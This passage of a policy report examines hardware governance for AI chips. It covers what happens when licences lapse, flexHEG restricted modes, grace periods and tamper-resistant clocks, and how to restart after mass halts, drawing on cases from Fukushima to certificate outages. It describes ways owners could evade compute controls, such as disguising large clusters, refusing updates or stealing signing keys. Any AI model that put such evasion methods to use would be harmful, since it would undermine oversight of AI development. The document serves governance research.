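It is unclear whether anyone would respond quickly to a report. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require about ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would write regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress, which would leave little time to track down chips worldwide that had stopped responding.

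A bill that has passed the US Senate would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected as a result of their information and require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

### NVIDIA's monitoring software

NVIDIA has meanwhile built something close to what Reber said he preferred, software that monitors chips but cannot stop them. In 2025 the company presented this software, which became Fleet Intelligence, as optional. Jacobs noted at the time that a smuggler could decline to install it, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

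NVIDIA has since made the software harder to decline. It reportedly began requiring it from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The requirement it announced in November 2026 covers companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI processors, known as "neoclouds". NVIDIA also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery.

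Nvidia has so far disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). It also hasn't given a starting date or explained how it will check locations during audits (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). But it can punish a customer without a kill switch by refusing to sell it more chips. That would matter much more to a growing cloud company than to a smuggler who already has all the chips he wants.

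### Owners who do not fear punishment

The main objection is that punishment comes too late. Some owners do not fear it, and some need to succeed only once. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that malicious actors may care little about unenforced rules, and partly for that reason they want verification to support timely enforcement.

Outside enforcement can still stop a violation before the harm is done. Suppose that a forbidden training run takes three months and that chips must report every week. Inspectors might take a week to notice that the reports had stopped, give the owner two weeks to fix the fault and need another two to get into the building. They would arrive after five weeks, with most of the run still to go, and could cut the power. Chips that fail closed would usually stop the run sooner, though they too would keep working until the owner's last licence ran out.

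Relying on inspections while chips keep running works only if the violation is slow. Running an AI model takes far less computing power than training it, and someone with a stolen copy of a dangerous model might do what they wanted in two days. Inspectors who arrived weeks later could only collect evidence. Failing closed would not reliably help either if the chip had a week left on its licence. The authoriser could issue licences for only a few hours at a time, but then every brief outage would threaten honest users.

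Terrorists, the usual example of people whom punishment does not deter, are unlikely to own thousands of AI chips. They would have to rent, steal or buy them through somebody with a business to lose, and penalties can still deter that intermediary. Penalties work slowly, judging by the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US and Singaporean authorities have investigated for more than a year over suspected chip diversion. The company denies any wrongdoing.

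A powerful state is harder to deal with because it can keep inspectors out. Its treaty partners would learn that something was wrong and could impose sanctions or abandon their own restraint, but they could not switch off the chips. Hardware that fails closed might shut them off, but only if it withstood tampering by the state's engineers.

The clearest case against a fail-open default is chips already smuggled into a country beyond the authority's reach. American officials could prosecute the middlemen and block the next shipment, but the delivered chips would keep working until they wore out.

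## The case for a restricted mode between the two

When a licence lapses, the chip could also keep a smaller set of permissions, which the flexHEG reports call a baseline ruleset. If the operating licence or the rules on the device expire, the guarantee processor falls back to a fixed list of things the chip may always do, and no authority can shorten that list. An owner might lose the ability to train a large AI model, for example, but could still run a small one.

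A chip that cannot tell a revoked licence from a broken network may still be able to tell what work it is doing. That helps because the machines a licensing scheme most needs to stop are mostly not the ones people would miss in an outage. Dangerous training takes thousands of connected chips, while a CT scanner may need only one. A rule that distinguishes between them can stop the training cluster and keep the scanner running, whether the licence was revoked or the network failed.

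A restricted mode needs more capable hardware than an off-switch. Petrie meant his 2024 design only to enable or disable chips, whatever they were computing. To enforce a baseline, the guarantee processor has to check what the chip is computing or which other chips it is connected to. The guarantee processor's own firmware must also be intact, because if it fails the signature check, the device has no trusted program left to enforce the limits. A baseline therefore helps when permissions expire but does little about altered firmware.

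### Small clusters

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests always allowing clusters that are too small to do anything highly dangerous, or so small that restricting them would be futile. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. At that rate, a hundred of them would need 16 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the flexHEG designers use as an example of a training limit.

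The harder part is making sure that a cluster really is small. The owner of 10,000 chips could declare them to be a hundred separate clusters and then connect them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a way to control which chips can exchange data:

1. The operator declares which devices will communicate, giving a unique ID for each.
2. Each guarantee processor lists the devices to which it will send data and looks up their public keys.
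3. It generates a random session key, encrypts the key so that only those devices can read it, and sends it to them.
4. It encrypts all outgoing data with the session key, so a chip outside the declared group cannot read it.

In restricted mode, the guarantee processors could refuse to join any group above the permitted size. A guarantee processor can either request approval for the connections and the keys from an external governance system or check a table stored on the device. Only the stored table would work reliably in restricted mode, because the external system may be down.

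The owner could still carry data between clusters by other routes, so the flexHEG designers also want to verify that little data can leave each cluster. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. Suppose each exchange involves 200 gigabytes and the run needs 100,000 exchanges. At 900 gigabytes a second, the speed of the fast links between H100s, the exchanges would take about six hours. Over a one-gigabit internet connection, they would take about five years. A cap on outside bandwidth could allow ordinary internet use and still prevent an owner from joining many small clusters into a large one.

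Nobody seems to know where the cap should be. Some scientific simulations use many connected chips, as frontier training does. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what limit would stop frontier training but allow legitimate high-performance computing. A cap that works today would also become too loose if developers found ways to train with fewer exchanges between chips. Chips with built-in networking limits do not exist yet, Ansari reports.

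### Workloads signed in advance

An authority could also sign particular workloads as safe, and the chip would keep running them after its licence lapsed, even in a cluster too large for unapproved work. Examples from the flexHEG proposal include a specific AI model with specific safeguards and commonly run simulations that don't involve AI.

The authority would presumably sign a digital fingerprint of the model and its software, and the guarantee processor would check it against whatever the owner had loaded. If somebody retrained the model or removed a filter, the fingerprint would no longer match. *Technical Options* describes a stricter check for workloads in general, in which the developer declares every operation in advance. This suits a model that performs the same steps on every input, but not a "mixture of experts", a common type of model that sends each input to only some of its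 parts.

Signing has the side effect of freezing software. A hospital could keep using the scan-reading program it had when the authoriser went down, but fixing a bug in the program would change its fingerprint and require a new signature. That hardly matters in an outage of a few days. If somebody destroyed the signing keys, though, the hospital could never install another fix without leaving the approved list.

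Control of the signatures is also a problem. The flexHEG designers warn that individual states could undermine international rules by approving their own workloads. A thief who stole the signing key could also do more lasting damage than one who stole an ordinary licensing key, because forged permanent approvals, unlike forged licences, would never expire.

### Slowing everything down

The crudest restricted mode slows the chip for every task. *Technical Options* suggests a minimal version of the rules that cannot be revoked and that partly throttles performance, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* offers a severe slowdown as an alternative to shutdown. The RAND scheme leaves an unlicensed GPU with 1% of its performance. Ansari notes that this scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks and unlocks processor features.

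Throttling is simpler to build because the chip does not have to identify the workload, but for the same reason it slows every workload. At 1% speed, 10,000 chips do roughly the work of a hundred, which rules out frontier training. A hospital scanner that normally builds an image in three seconds would need five minutes. Milder throttling would disrupt the hospital less but be easier to overcome. If chips lost 80% of their speed, a developer could make up the loss with five times as many chips, or wait five times as long.

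More selective throttling may be possible. Ma and Forzani simulated separate controls for prefill, when a language model processes the prompt, and decode, when it generates the answer piece by piece. Both stages use the L2 cache, a store of data on the chip. Making the cache eight times slower cut decode performance by about 80% and barely affected prefill. Cutting its capacity to an eighth had the opposite effect. Performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second, so a chip could enter and leave a restricted mode almost instantly. They tested only inference, the running of finished models, so it is unclear whether such controls could block training while leaving a medical program usable.

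### A bill of rights for computing

A baseline would also limit deliberate abuse by the authoriser. The flexHEG designers compare it to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee owners some forms of computing whatever the authoriser later decided. Aarne and Petrie point out that nobody could then universally censor sufficiently small AI models. The guarantee has to be irrevocable, because an authoriser that could withdraw the baseline would still have a complete off-switch.

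David "Davidad" Dalrymple, the researcher who originated the flexHEG concept, has a similar aim. In *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, he calls for updates that can permanently restrict what later updates may do, so that an authority can credibly promise never to block certain uses. He also wants the authority to disclose any rule that could stop a computation, so that it has no secret way to shut down somebody's AI service.

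A permanent baseline might make treaties easier to accept. A state that lost a vote on new rules could decline them and let its chips revert to the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy the major powers, which would probably not accept losing the ability to develop frontier AI indefinitely.

The flexHEG designers go further and suggest that if authorities signed most popular models and other common workloads as safe, most chips intended for inference could operate under the baseline all the time, without a licence. Owners would need a licence only to develop new models. An outage at the authoriser would then interrupt AI research but leave most other services unaffected. Engineers would also probably discover faults much sooner in a mode that most chips used every day than in an emergency mode that nobody had tried.

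Aarne and Petrie think such a division might even make it feasible to let any major state veto AI research and development. The veto would not stop the chips that run critical systems, as long as the baseline prevented anyone from using those chips for research. They add that with a baseline this broad, authorisers might not need a separate power to extend expired rules.

### How long to wait

Designers can also delay the restriction with a grace period. A longer grace period, like a longer licence, helps honest owners through an outage but also gives evaders more time to break the rules. *Technical Options* notes that if devices need a new licence only every three months, their owners can ignore a new rule for that long.

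Shorter intervals mean more work for operators, particularly those who keep their machines off the internet. The flexHEG designers suggest a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out, so that licences could arrive without any risk of secrets leaving. A diode alone would not be enough for Petrie's embedded off-switch, because the chip has to send out its random numbers before the authoriser can sign a licence.

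The published intervals vary enormously:

| Proposal | Interval | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Davidad | perhaps 10 minutes | new rules |
| Petrie, embedded off-switch | a day to several days | usage licence |
| Petrie, firmware design | just under a week in his sample | usage licence |
| Petrie, off-switch without cryptography | a month | usage licence |
| Aarne and Petrie | perhaps a month at first, later about three | firmware and rules |

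Three months is about 13,000 times as long as ten minutes, but the proposals have different purposes. Davidad wants authorities to be able to change the rules during an AI emergency. Aarne and Petrie are partly concerned with bugs, so they would start with short firmware lifetimes to make owners install early fixes quickly. They would lengthen the lifetimes as the firmware became more stable, and shorten them again if AI started to develop too fast for the rules.

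Petrie's monthly interval comes from a hardware limit. In that version, each security block shares a secret of 10,000 bits with the authoriser, and each licence reveals 50 of those bits. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half the secret. Daily licences could expose the whole secret in as little as 200 days.

Davidad's ten minutes is the interval between updates. The grace period, during which a chip keeps running normally without a new update, could be much longer. If a chip stopped after one missed update, any network fault of more than ten minutes would halt it. If it ran normally for another three days, an owner who blocked the updates could keep using it under the old rules for those three days. Frequent updates bring new rules to cooperative owners quickly, but only a shorter grace period would reduce the time available to owners who block them.

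Designers can set a shorter grace period if the chip then enters a restricted mode instead of halting. A week may be too short if a scanner stops working when the period ends, but a day might be enough if the scanner keeps working and only large clusters lose any function. The right length depends on what each kind of device does.

### Clocks and counters

A grace period is useless if the owner can change how the chip measures it. If the chip took the time from its host computer, the owner could keep setting the date back. If the period started again whenever the chip powered on, the owner could keep restarting the chip. The chip therefore needs its own protected clock or usage counter, and memory that preserves the reading when the power is off.

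Aarne and Petrie assume an onboard clock, which has to keep running while the chip is unplugged and so usually needs a battery. If the battery dies, the chip cannot distinguish an hour off from a year off, and its designers again have to choose between trusting the owner and assuming the worst.

A usage counter needs no battery, but it measures work instead of time, so a chip with a week's allowance would still have all of it after a year in a warehouse. *Technical Options* warns that an operator could secretly leave a chip idle to save up its allowance, and suggests usage reports as a partial remedy. With Petrie's embedded off-switch, the owner would have to keep stockpiled chips switched on, because losing power resets the allowance to zero.

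Counting operations helps people who use their machines lightly. An allowance that lasts a week in a training cluster running day and night would last more than five months in a scanner that runs for an hour a day. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, which O'Gara and colleagues report are relatively easy to track and harder to tamper with. But cycles can pass while a chip is waiting for work, so the scanner would lose some of this benefit.

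### Permissions that nobody can withdraw

The designers' main worry is that an irrevocable baseline would be hard to repair reliably. Suppose somebody found a way to make a large cluster look like many small ones. The authority could publish a fix, but it could not force evaders to install it by withholding a licence, so their chips would in effect fail open. The security module that CNAS proposes avoids this because a chip with outdated firmware would not run at all. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline "technically very challenging" for early versions of flexHEG and suggest that designers might add it later.

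Davidad is more optimistic about software. He cites HACMS, a US defence research project from 2013 to 2017 that in his view showed engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs. They use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The code that enforces a short list of permissions might be small enough for such a proof. He is less sure that anyone can rule out physical attacks. A proof also cannot establish that the specification was wise. If algorithms became much more efficient, a hundred chips might be enough to train something dangerous, and flawless software would still allow it.

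Authorities would have some influence over owners who refused updates. Aarne and Petrie suggest, for a related scheme, that chips used for research could withhold advanced models from any device that cannot attest that its firmware is recent. An owner who refused an update would keep the old permissions but could not get new models unless they leaked.

*Technical Options* identifies another difficulty, which is that a generous baseline leaves little to govern and a very strict one is almost the same as having none. The problem is worst for throttling, where a single setting applies to both the training cluster and the scanner. A limit on cluster size gives designers more choice, because a machine with one chip is unaffected whether the limit is ten chips or a thousand.

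Since authorities can add permissions later but cannot take them away, they have reason to start strict. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet" of this kind. After a serious AI incident, for example, new chips might run only small workloads and a few approved large ones, and authorities would gradually approve more. But early owners would have the least protection from outages, at a time when the licensing system was new and probably least reliable.

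Permanent approval is especially risky for AI models, because people may not discover what a model can do until long after its release. If users learned to bypass an approved model's safeguards, chips everywhere would still run it. Authorities could reserve permanent approval for software with much less of this risk, such as weather simulations, and approve AI models for, say, five years at a time. Inference chips would then depend on renewals again, but if authorities renewed each approval a year early, only an outage of more than a year would stop the chips.

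## Whether a halted computer is safe and can be restarted

The case for halting depends on a stopped computer doing no harm and on somebody being able to start it again. Both conditions hold for some machines. Safety engineers have a routine for checking whether a machine is safe to stop, and power companies know from experience how hard it can be to restart a large system.

### How engineers choose which way to fail

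Engineers first identify the hazard, then ask whether the machine has a safe state it can hold. If it does, they design the machine to enter that state automatically when it loses power or a signal.

Air brakes on trains work this way. Compressed air in a pipe running the length of the train holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts or the carriages separate, the pressure drops, and a valve on each carriage applies the brakes using air from the carriage's own tank. That tank can slowly leak, though, and release the brakes, so a crew that parks a train on a slope also has to set handbrakes.

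Chemical plants use a similar principle called "de-energise to trip". An electric current holds a fuel valve open against a spring. When a sensor detects dangerous pressure, the safety system cuts the current and the spring closes the valve. A severed cable or a dead power supply also cuts the current, so those faults close the valve too. The International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia describes two other ways to reach a safe state: cutting the power to a machine's motor and opening a valve to relieve pressure. It warns that such systems are not completely fail-safe, because they may not work when needed.

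A plant built like this will sometimes stop for no good reason. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a "safe failure" to include a fault that triggers the safety function when nothing called for it (the definition is reproduced in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*). According to the IEC (2022), which publishes the standard, a system with high "safety integrity" has a low rate of dangerous failures. A shutdown system could therefore have high safety integrity and still often stop the plant needlessly. The owner would lose production, but if the plant is safe when stopped, nobody would be hurt.

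The definition depends on choosing the right safe state. If a governance chip's designers declared "halted" the safe state, they would have to count every wrongful halt as a safe failure, even one that stopped a ventilator.

Engineers often reverse the circuit where a needless trip could hurt someone. A system that floods a room with fire-suppressing gas usually needs a current to release the gas, so that a broken wire won't release it and suffocate the people inside. But a broken wire could also leave the room unprotected in a fire, so designers add circuits that keep testing the wiring.

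The equivalent governance chip would run until it received a signed order to stop. Designers of gas systems can usually assume that the occupants want the system to work, but a chip's owner might cut its wiring on purpose, so the wiring would be harder to protect.

### Machines with no safe way to stop

On a fly-by-wire airliner, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical commands to the rudder and other control surfaces. If all the computers halted in mid-air, the pilots would have little or no control. Since the aircraft has no safe state until it lands, designers make the system "fail operational", meaning it keeps working after a fault.

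Airliners use several flight computers that check one another. A computer that detects a fault in itself, or disagrees with the others, stops controlling the aircraft and another takes over. Each computer fails closed so that the aircraft can keep flying. This works only if the computers don't all fail together, so manufacturers often use different processors and have separate teams write the software. Some airliners also have a kind of restricted mode. If too many sensors or computers fail, the system switches to simpler rules that give the pilots more direct control but less protection from their own mistakes.

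Spare computers wouldn't help a hospital with a lapsed licence if their chips relied on the same authoriser, because they would halt for the same reason and probably at about the same time. To get the benefit that airlines get from using different processors, the hospital would need computers whose chips relied on different authorisers, but evaders would then look for the laxest one.

Nuclear reactors are also hard to stop safely. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and will melt unless it is cooled. Unit 1 at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan had two isolation condensers for this purpose. Each took steam from the reactor, cooled it in pipes that ran through a tank of water, and returned the condensed water to the reactor.

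These pipes ran outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so a broken pipe could have released radioactive steam. The designers therefore added a fail-safe, which the official investigation describes in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*:

1. Sensors compare the pressure on the outer and inner sides of a bend in the pipe. A break makes the steam flow much faster, which increases the difference.
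2. If one pressure is more than three times the other, a detection circuit switches off.
3. The loss of current in that circuit starts motors that close the condenser's valves, two inside the containment and two outside.
4. The valves stay closed until an operator resets the system.

The valves close when the detection circuit's current stops, which happens if a pipe bursts or if the circuit loses power. The circuit cannot distinguish the two, just as a governance chip with an empty meter cannot distinguish a revocation from an outage.

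On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off Unit 1's mains electricity at about 14:47, and its emergency diesel generators took over. A tsunami then flooded the station, stopping the generators at about 15:37 and knocking out the battery supply. The investigators found no sign of a burst pipe. They think the detection circuit lost power and the valves began to close, and that the unit probably lost almost all its cooling soon after the wave arrived. The Science Council of Japan (2017) also estimates that the loss of power closed the valves almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on.

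Physical evidence supports this. One valve that the operators had left open was fully shut when the power company checked it in October 2011. One condenser's tank was still about 65% full, compared with the usual 80%, and the investigators attributed most of the loss to cooling before the tsunami. If the condenser had been cooling the reactor properly, a full load of water would have lasted only about six hours.

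The fail-safe was only one reason the cooling stopped. Before the tsunami, the operators had been opening and closing one valve by hand to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and they had probably just closed it when the generators stopped. The motors on the inner valves seem to have lost power while the valves were closing, which left them partly open. When the operators reopened the outer valves that evening, the inner ones probably let too little steam through to cool the reactor.

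The staff also did not realise that the valves had closed. The indicator lamps were dark, the shift team did not know that the valves closed on a loss of power, and nobody at the station or at company headquarters suggested that they might have. At 17:15 engineers calculated that the water would fall to the top of the fuel in about an hour. The owner of a governance chip would similarly need to know that it had halted for lack of a licence, or might waste hours looking for a broken part.

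The designers had planned mainly for a burst pipe, and closing the valves was the right response to that. In a flood it was the wrong response, because it removed the protection against overheating. A governance chip designed mainly to prevent forbidden computing could cause similar trouble in a machine where the main danger is that it might stop.

### Doors and nuclear weapons

Engineers sometimes have to guard against two opposite hazards at once. An electric door lock, for example, has to keep thieves out during a power cut without trapping people in a fire. A common solution is to keep the door locked from the outside and fit a mechanical handle on the inside that always opens it. This works because the thief and the person escaping are on different sides of the door.

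A governance chip could treat finishing a job differently from starting one. *Control systems*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, lists separate functions for ending a hazard that has begun and for preventing actions that might start one. Similarly, a chip whose licence had lapsed could let a hospital finish a scan and retrieve its patients' records but refuse to begin new work. This would also let someone evading the rules finish one last job. The chip would therefore need a time limit, since a scan takes minutes but a large training run can take months.

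Designers of nuclear weapons call a similar conflict "always/never". A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it to, and must never detonate otherwise. To meet the "never" requirement, American designers have used coded locks and components that block the firing signal unless they receive a particular pattern. They also include parts that fail early in a fire, which disables the weapon before the blocking components can fail. Each of these measures adds a way for the weapon to fail when the proper authority orders its use.

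Governments protect the "always" side mostly by having many weapons and several ways to send orders, so one dud matters little if the others work. But if every weapon needs a code and an enemy kills everyone who knows it, none of the weapons can be used. Partly for that reason, Britain has reportedly left coded locks off its submarine missiles and relies on the discipline of the crews.

Governance chips have the same two requirements as nuclear weapon locks, since they should always run authorised work and never run forbidden work. They differ in what happens when a lock wrongly blocks use. A nuclear weapon normally sits unused, so this fault causes no trouble on an ordinary day, but on a phone or a drug pump it causes a problem within minutes.

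### A cluster, a hospital and everything at once

A training cluster mostly passes the engineers' test of whether a system is safe when halted and can be restarted. If the hazard is forbidden training, halting the chips removes it, and they can stay halted indefinitely. Developers regularly save a model's state during training, so after a sudden stop they lose only the work since the last save and the time spent waiting for a new licence.

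A halt cannot undo training that has already finished. Once somebody has copied a dangerous model to other machines, switching off the cluster that trained it removes only part of the hazard.

Halting many clusters at once could also disturb the power supply. A million H100s, at up to about 700 watts each, can draw 700 megawatts, and a grid operator would have to cope with losing that demand instantly. Authorisers could reduce this risk by staggering expiry times across clusters, or by having chips slow down over several minutes before they stop.

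In a hospital, whether a computer can halt safely depends on what it runs. A scanner can stop safely between patients if nobody will need it soon. A ventilator in use cannot stop safely unless a nurse is there to ventilate the patient by hand. The hospital as a whole can switch to paper records and send ambulances elsewhere, which might be tolerable for a day or two if other hospitals are open.

The spare flight computer, the next hospital and the other missiles can act as substitutes because they have not failed too. If all devices trust the same key, one event can disable both a machine and its substitute. If every device halted together, people would still have paper, batteries and stored fuel, but these run out. A worldwide halt is therefore not a safe state, because society could not sustain it for long.

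### Restarting a dead power grid

Spain and Portugal lost electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the official Expert Panel's final report. The collapse involved many machines that shut down to protect themselves.

Power plants disconnect from the grid when high voltage could damage their equipment. But before the blackout of 28 April 2025, plants in southern Spain were also helping to hold the voltage down, so each one that disconnected pushed it higher for the others. In about 78 seconds, the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation. Some plants had disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to many interacting causes. One was that many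 plants disconnected together, although disconnecting was a reasonable response for a single plant.

The grid's emergency systems worked as designed and cut off customers to balance a shortage of generation, but this did not stop the runaway voltage. As at Fukushima, the automatic protection was suited to a different emergency.

Restarting a grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start, and their pumps, fans and control systems normally take it from the grid. A few stations can "black start", or start on their own, often with batteries or a diesel generator. Operators use each of these stations to power a small area, or island, and add customers gradually so that supply and demand stay equal. They then join the islands together.

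ENTSO-E's chronology (2025) covers most of the recovery. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) adds the number of islands running by mid-afternoon, and the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) reports when customers had their power back.

| Spanish time | Step | Time since the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | First line from France live | 11 minutes |
| 13:04 | Link with Morocco live | 31 minutes |
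| 15:30 | Eight islands running in Spain | about 3 hours |
| 16:11 | First black-start plant running in Portugal | 3 hours 38 minutes |
| 18:36 | First line from Spain to Portugal live | 6 hours 3 minutes |
| 00:22 | Portuguese transmission grid restored | 11 hours 49 minutes |
| 04:00 | Spanish transmission grid restored | about 15½ hours |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand restored | about 18½ hours |

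Outside help made a great difference. Spain had a live line from France within minutes. Portugal's only neighbour, Spain, had also lost power, so Portugal had to rely on two black-start plants, both of which failed at first. Several of Spain's own black-start attempts also failed, in regions including Galicia and Andalusia, which operators then had to power from neighbouring areas. Even so, heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that observers considered the recovery a masterstroke.

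If a licensing failure halted every computer in the world, every country would have to restart alone, as Portugal first did, but none would have a running neighbour to connect to later in the day.

The Spanish and Portuguese transmission operators also kept their voice communications, although voice systems failed at some local distribution companies and power plants, which slowed the recovery. A mass halt of computers could have disabled the transmission operators' systems too.

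### Engineers locked out at Facebook

On 4 October 2021, Facebook disconnected itself from the internet for about seven hours. An engineer doing routine maintenance issued a command that accidentally cut all the links between the company's data centres. A bug in the software that should have blocked the command let it through.

The cut links then set off a safety rule. Facebook's smaller sites run name servers, which translate a web address into the numerical address of a computer. Facebook (2021) explained afterwards that a name server stops announcing itself to the rest of the internet when it cannot reach the data centres, because the rule treats this as a sign that the server's own connection is faulty. Failing closed in this way is sensible for one site, since users can go to another. That day, every site lost contact with the data centres at once, so all the name servers stopped announcing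 themselves and nobody outside could find them, although they still worked.

Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* describes what slowed the repair. Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because the network was down, and the loss of the name servers broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate. Employees could not get into their offices because the security system depended on Facebook's own logins. The company sent engineers to the data centres, where strict security delayed them and the equipment was hard to modify even from inside the building.

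They also restored the service in stages, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the service again. The company had rehearsed for this in what it called "storm" drills.

Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's head of infrastructure, thought the stronger everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is reasonable for a social network. His engineers could also get in once they had gone through the procedures. But governance chips are meant to resist their owners, so an engineer standing next to a halted machine might have no legitimate way to restart it.

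One possible remedy is to let a governance chip keep running after it loses its authorisation if all the chips around it have lost theirs too. Some systems that distribute web traffic already work this way. If every server appears unhealthy, they keep sending traffic, because the test is more likely to be wrong. However, an evader with 10,000 chips could disconnect the whole building, and every chip would keep running because its neighbours had also lost their authorisation.

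### What a restart would require

Suppose every device needs a licence and all the licences have lapsed. The authoriser's signing server has halted for lack of a licence, so it cannot issue any, including its own. The routers that would carry new licences have also halted, as have the phones of the people who might fix the system.

A long outage at the authoriser would be enough to cause this without any attack, and so would a certificate that somebody forgot to renew. A large blackout could also cause it if the chips, like Petrie's embedded off-switch, start with no allowance after losing power. If Spain's power stations and phone network had used such chips, any computer without backup power would have needed a new licence before it could help restore the grid, and the phone network would have needed the grid to deliver that licence.

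The authoriser would therefore need a small set of machines that can run without new licences, much as a power grid needs black-start plants. This set would have to include the signing equipment and enough of the power and communications systems to support it. Designers could leave governance chips out of these machines, give them licences lasting for years, or have them accept a separate key. Evaders would seek out exempt machines, but a few thousand ordinary servers in guarded buildings could do little frontier training, and inspectors could visit them in person.

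The authoriser would also need a way to deliver the licences. Couriers could bring them to a few hundred data centres, but not to every phone and pump. If ten billion devices each needed their own licence, an authoriser that signed 100,000 a second would take about 28 hours to sign them all. At 10,000 a second, it would take more than 11 days. Many hospitals would run out of generator fuel well before then, and they might struggle to get more if fuel pumps and delivery trucks had halted too.

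A single emergency licence that every device accepts would be much quicker to issue than a separate licence for each device, because the authoriser could sign it once and broadcast it by radio. Numbering these licences, as in Petrie's firmware design, would stop a device from using the same one twice. Petrie's embedded design could not use such a broadcast, because each licence must match a random number that the chip has just generated.

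An emergency licence would restart the evaders' chips as well. The authoriser could limit the damage by issuing a licence that lasts only a few days and allows only small workloads. It would also have to guard the signing key, because a thief could use the key to restart every chip the authoriser had deliberately stopped.

If everything restarted at once, billions of devices might request licences in the same minute and overwhelm the servers, much as returning traffic threatened Facebook's data centres. Each device could wait a random time before sending its request, which would spread out the load. Governments would also have to decide in advance which services to restart first. Power stations and phone networks would probably have to come before hospitals, because a hospital on generators can wait a few hours but will eventually need both.

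A restricted mode would avoid most of this work. A router, a phone or a signing server rarely needs to be part of a large cluster, so a rule that limited only large clusters would leave these recovery tools running. A restricted mode would not help if the firmware failed its signature check, so it would still be sensible to keep some machines outside the system.

A plan of this kind would need practice to be credible. After the Iberian blackout, the Expert Panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years, joint exercises for the companies involved, and at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public networks. Some of the plants that failed to start in April 2025 existed partly for such an emergency. Governance chips would need similar tests, in which the authoriser actually let licences lapse. The authoriser could start with one data centre and then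 try a town, where it would probably find undocumented dependencies. Few governments would agree to switch off a whole country for a drill, so the first full test might be a real emergency.

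## How often trust chains break with no one at fault

A restart plan matters less if governance chips would rarely halt by mistake. Nobody has run such chips at scale, so the best evidence comes from older systems that also stop working when they cannot verify a signature. In recent years, several of these have failed without any attack, usually because somebody made a mistake, and millions of people who had done nothing wrong lost service.

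In three of the best-known cases, someone mistakenly let a certificate expire. A certificate is a signed file that identifies the owner of a public key. It has an expiry date so that a stolen or outdated key does not stay in use forever. Software that fails closed rejects the certificate after that date, even if no one has supplied a replacement.

### Ericsson, Mozilla and Google

At 4:30 on the morning of 6 December 2018, customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data connections. *O2 network outage* (2019), the investigation report by the telecoms regulator Ofcom, traces the failure to network software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson that stopped working when a certificate embedded in it expired. O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes, but the cause was so unusual that finding a fix took about 12 hours. Engineers then restored services in stages to avoid overloading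 the network, and the outage lasted almost 23 hours in total.

The O2 outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, or 32 million people counting other brands that use its network, according to ITPro's *O2 outage*. London's transport timetable service and some NHS trusts also had trouble, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018). Operators elsewhere ran the same Ericsson software. Daffron and Quantrill (2018) reported in *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* that more than 11 countries were affected, including Japan.

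Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps. Nobody had told O2 about the embedded certificate, and its tests of new software were not designed to find one. A hospital that bought machines with governance chips could likewise do everything a regulator expected and still lose the use of those machines through an error at a company it had never dealt with.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a similar failure five months later, although some of its staff knew the expiry date was coming. Firefox runs an add-on, such as an ad blocker, only if the add-on's signature leads back to a root certificate built into the browser. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons relied on the same intermediate certificate to link them to the root. That intermediate certificate expired just after 1:00 UTC on 4 May 2019, and almost all add-ons stopped working for millions of people.

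Mozilla had already generated a replacement certificate, according to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019). The staff who ran the signing servers saw no urgency because they believed the browser ignored expiry dates. The browser's developers had turned off the date check for one type of certificate after an earlier outage, but they may not have realised the check still applied to intermediate certificates. The test plan did not cover expiry or how the browser would behave on future dates, which Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) calls a fundamental oversight.

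The failure spread gradually, because Firefox rechecks add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user. As Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains, the company quickly sent out a change that stopped the rechecks, which protected people whose add-ons still worked. In effect, Mozilla switched those browsers to fail open while it prepared a repair.

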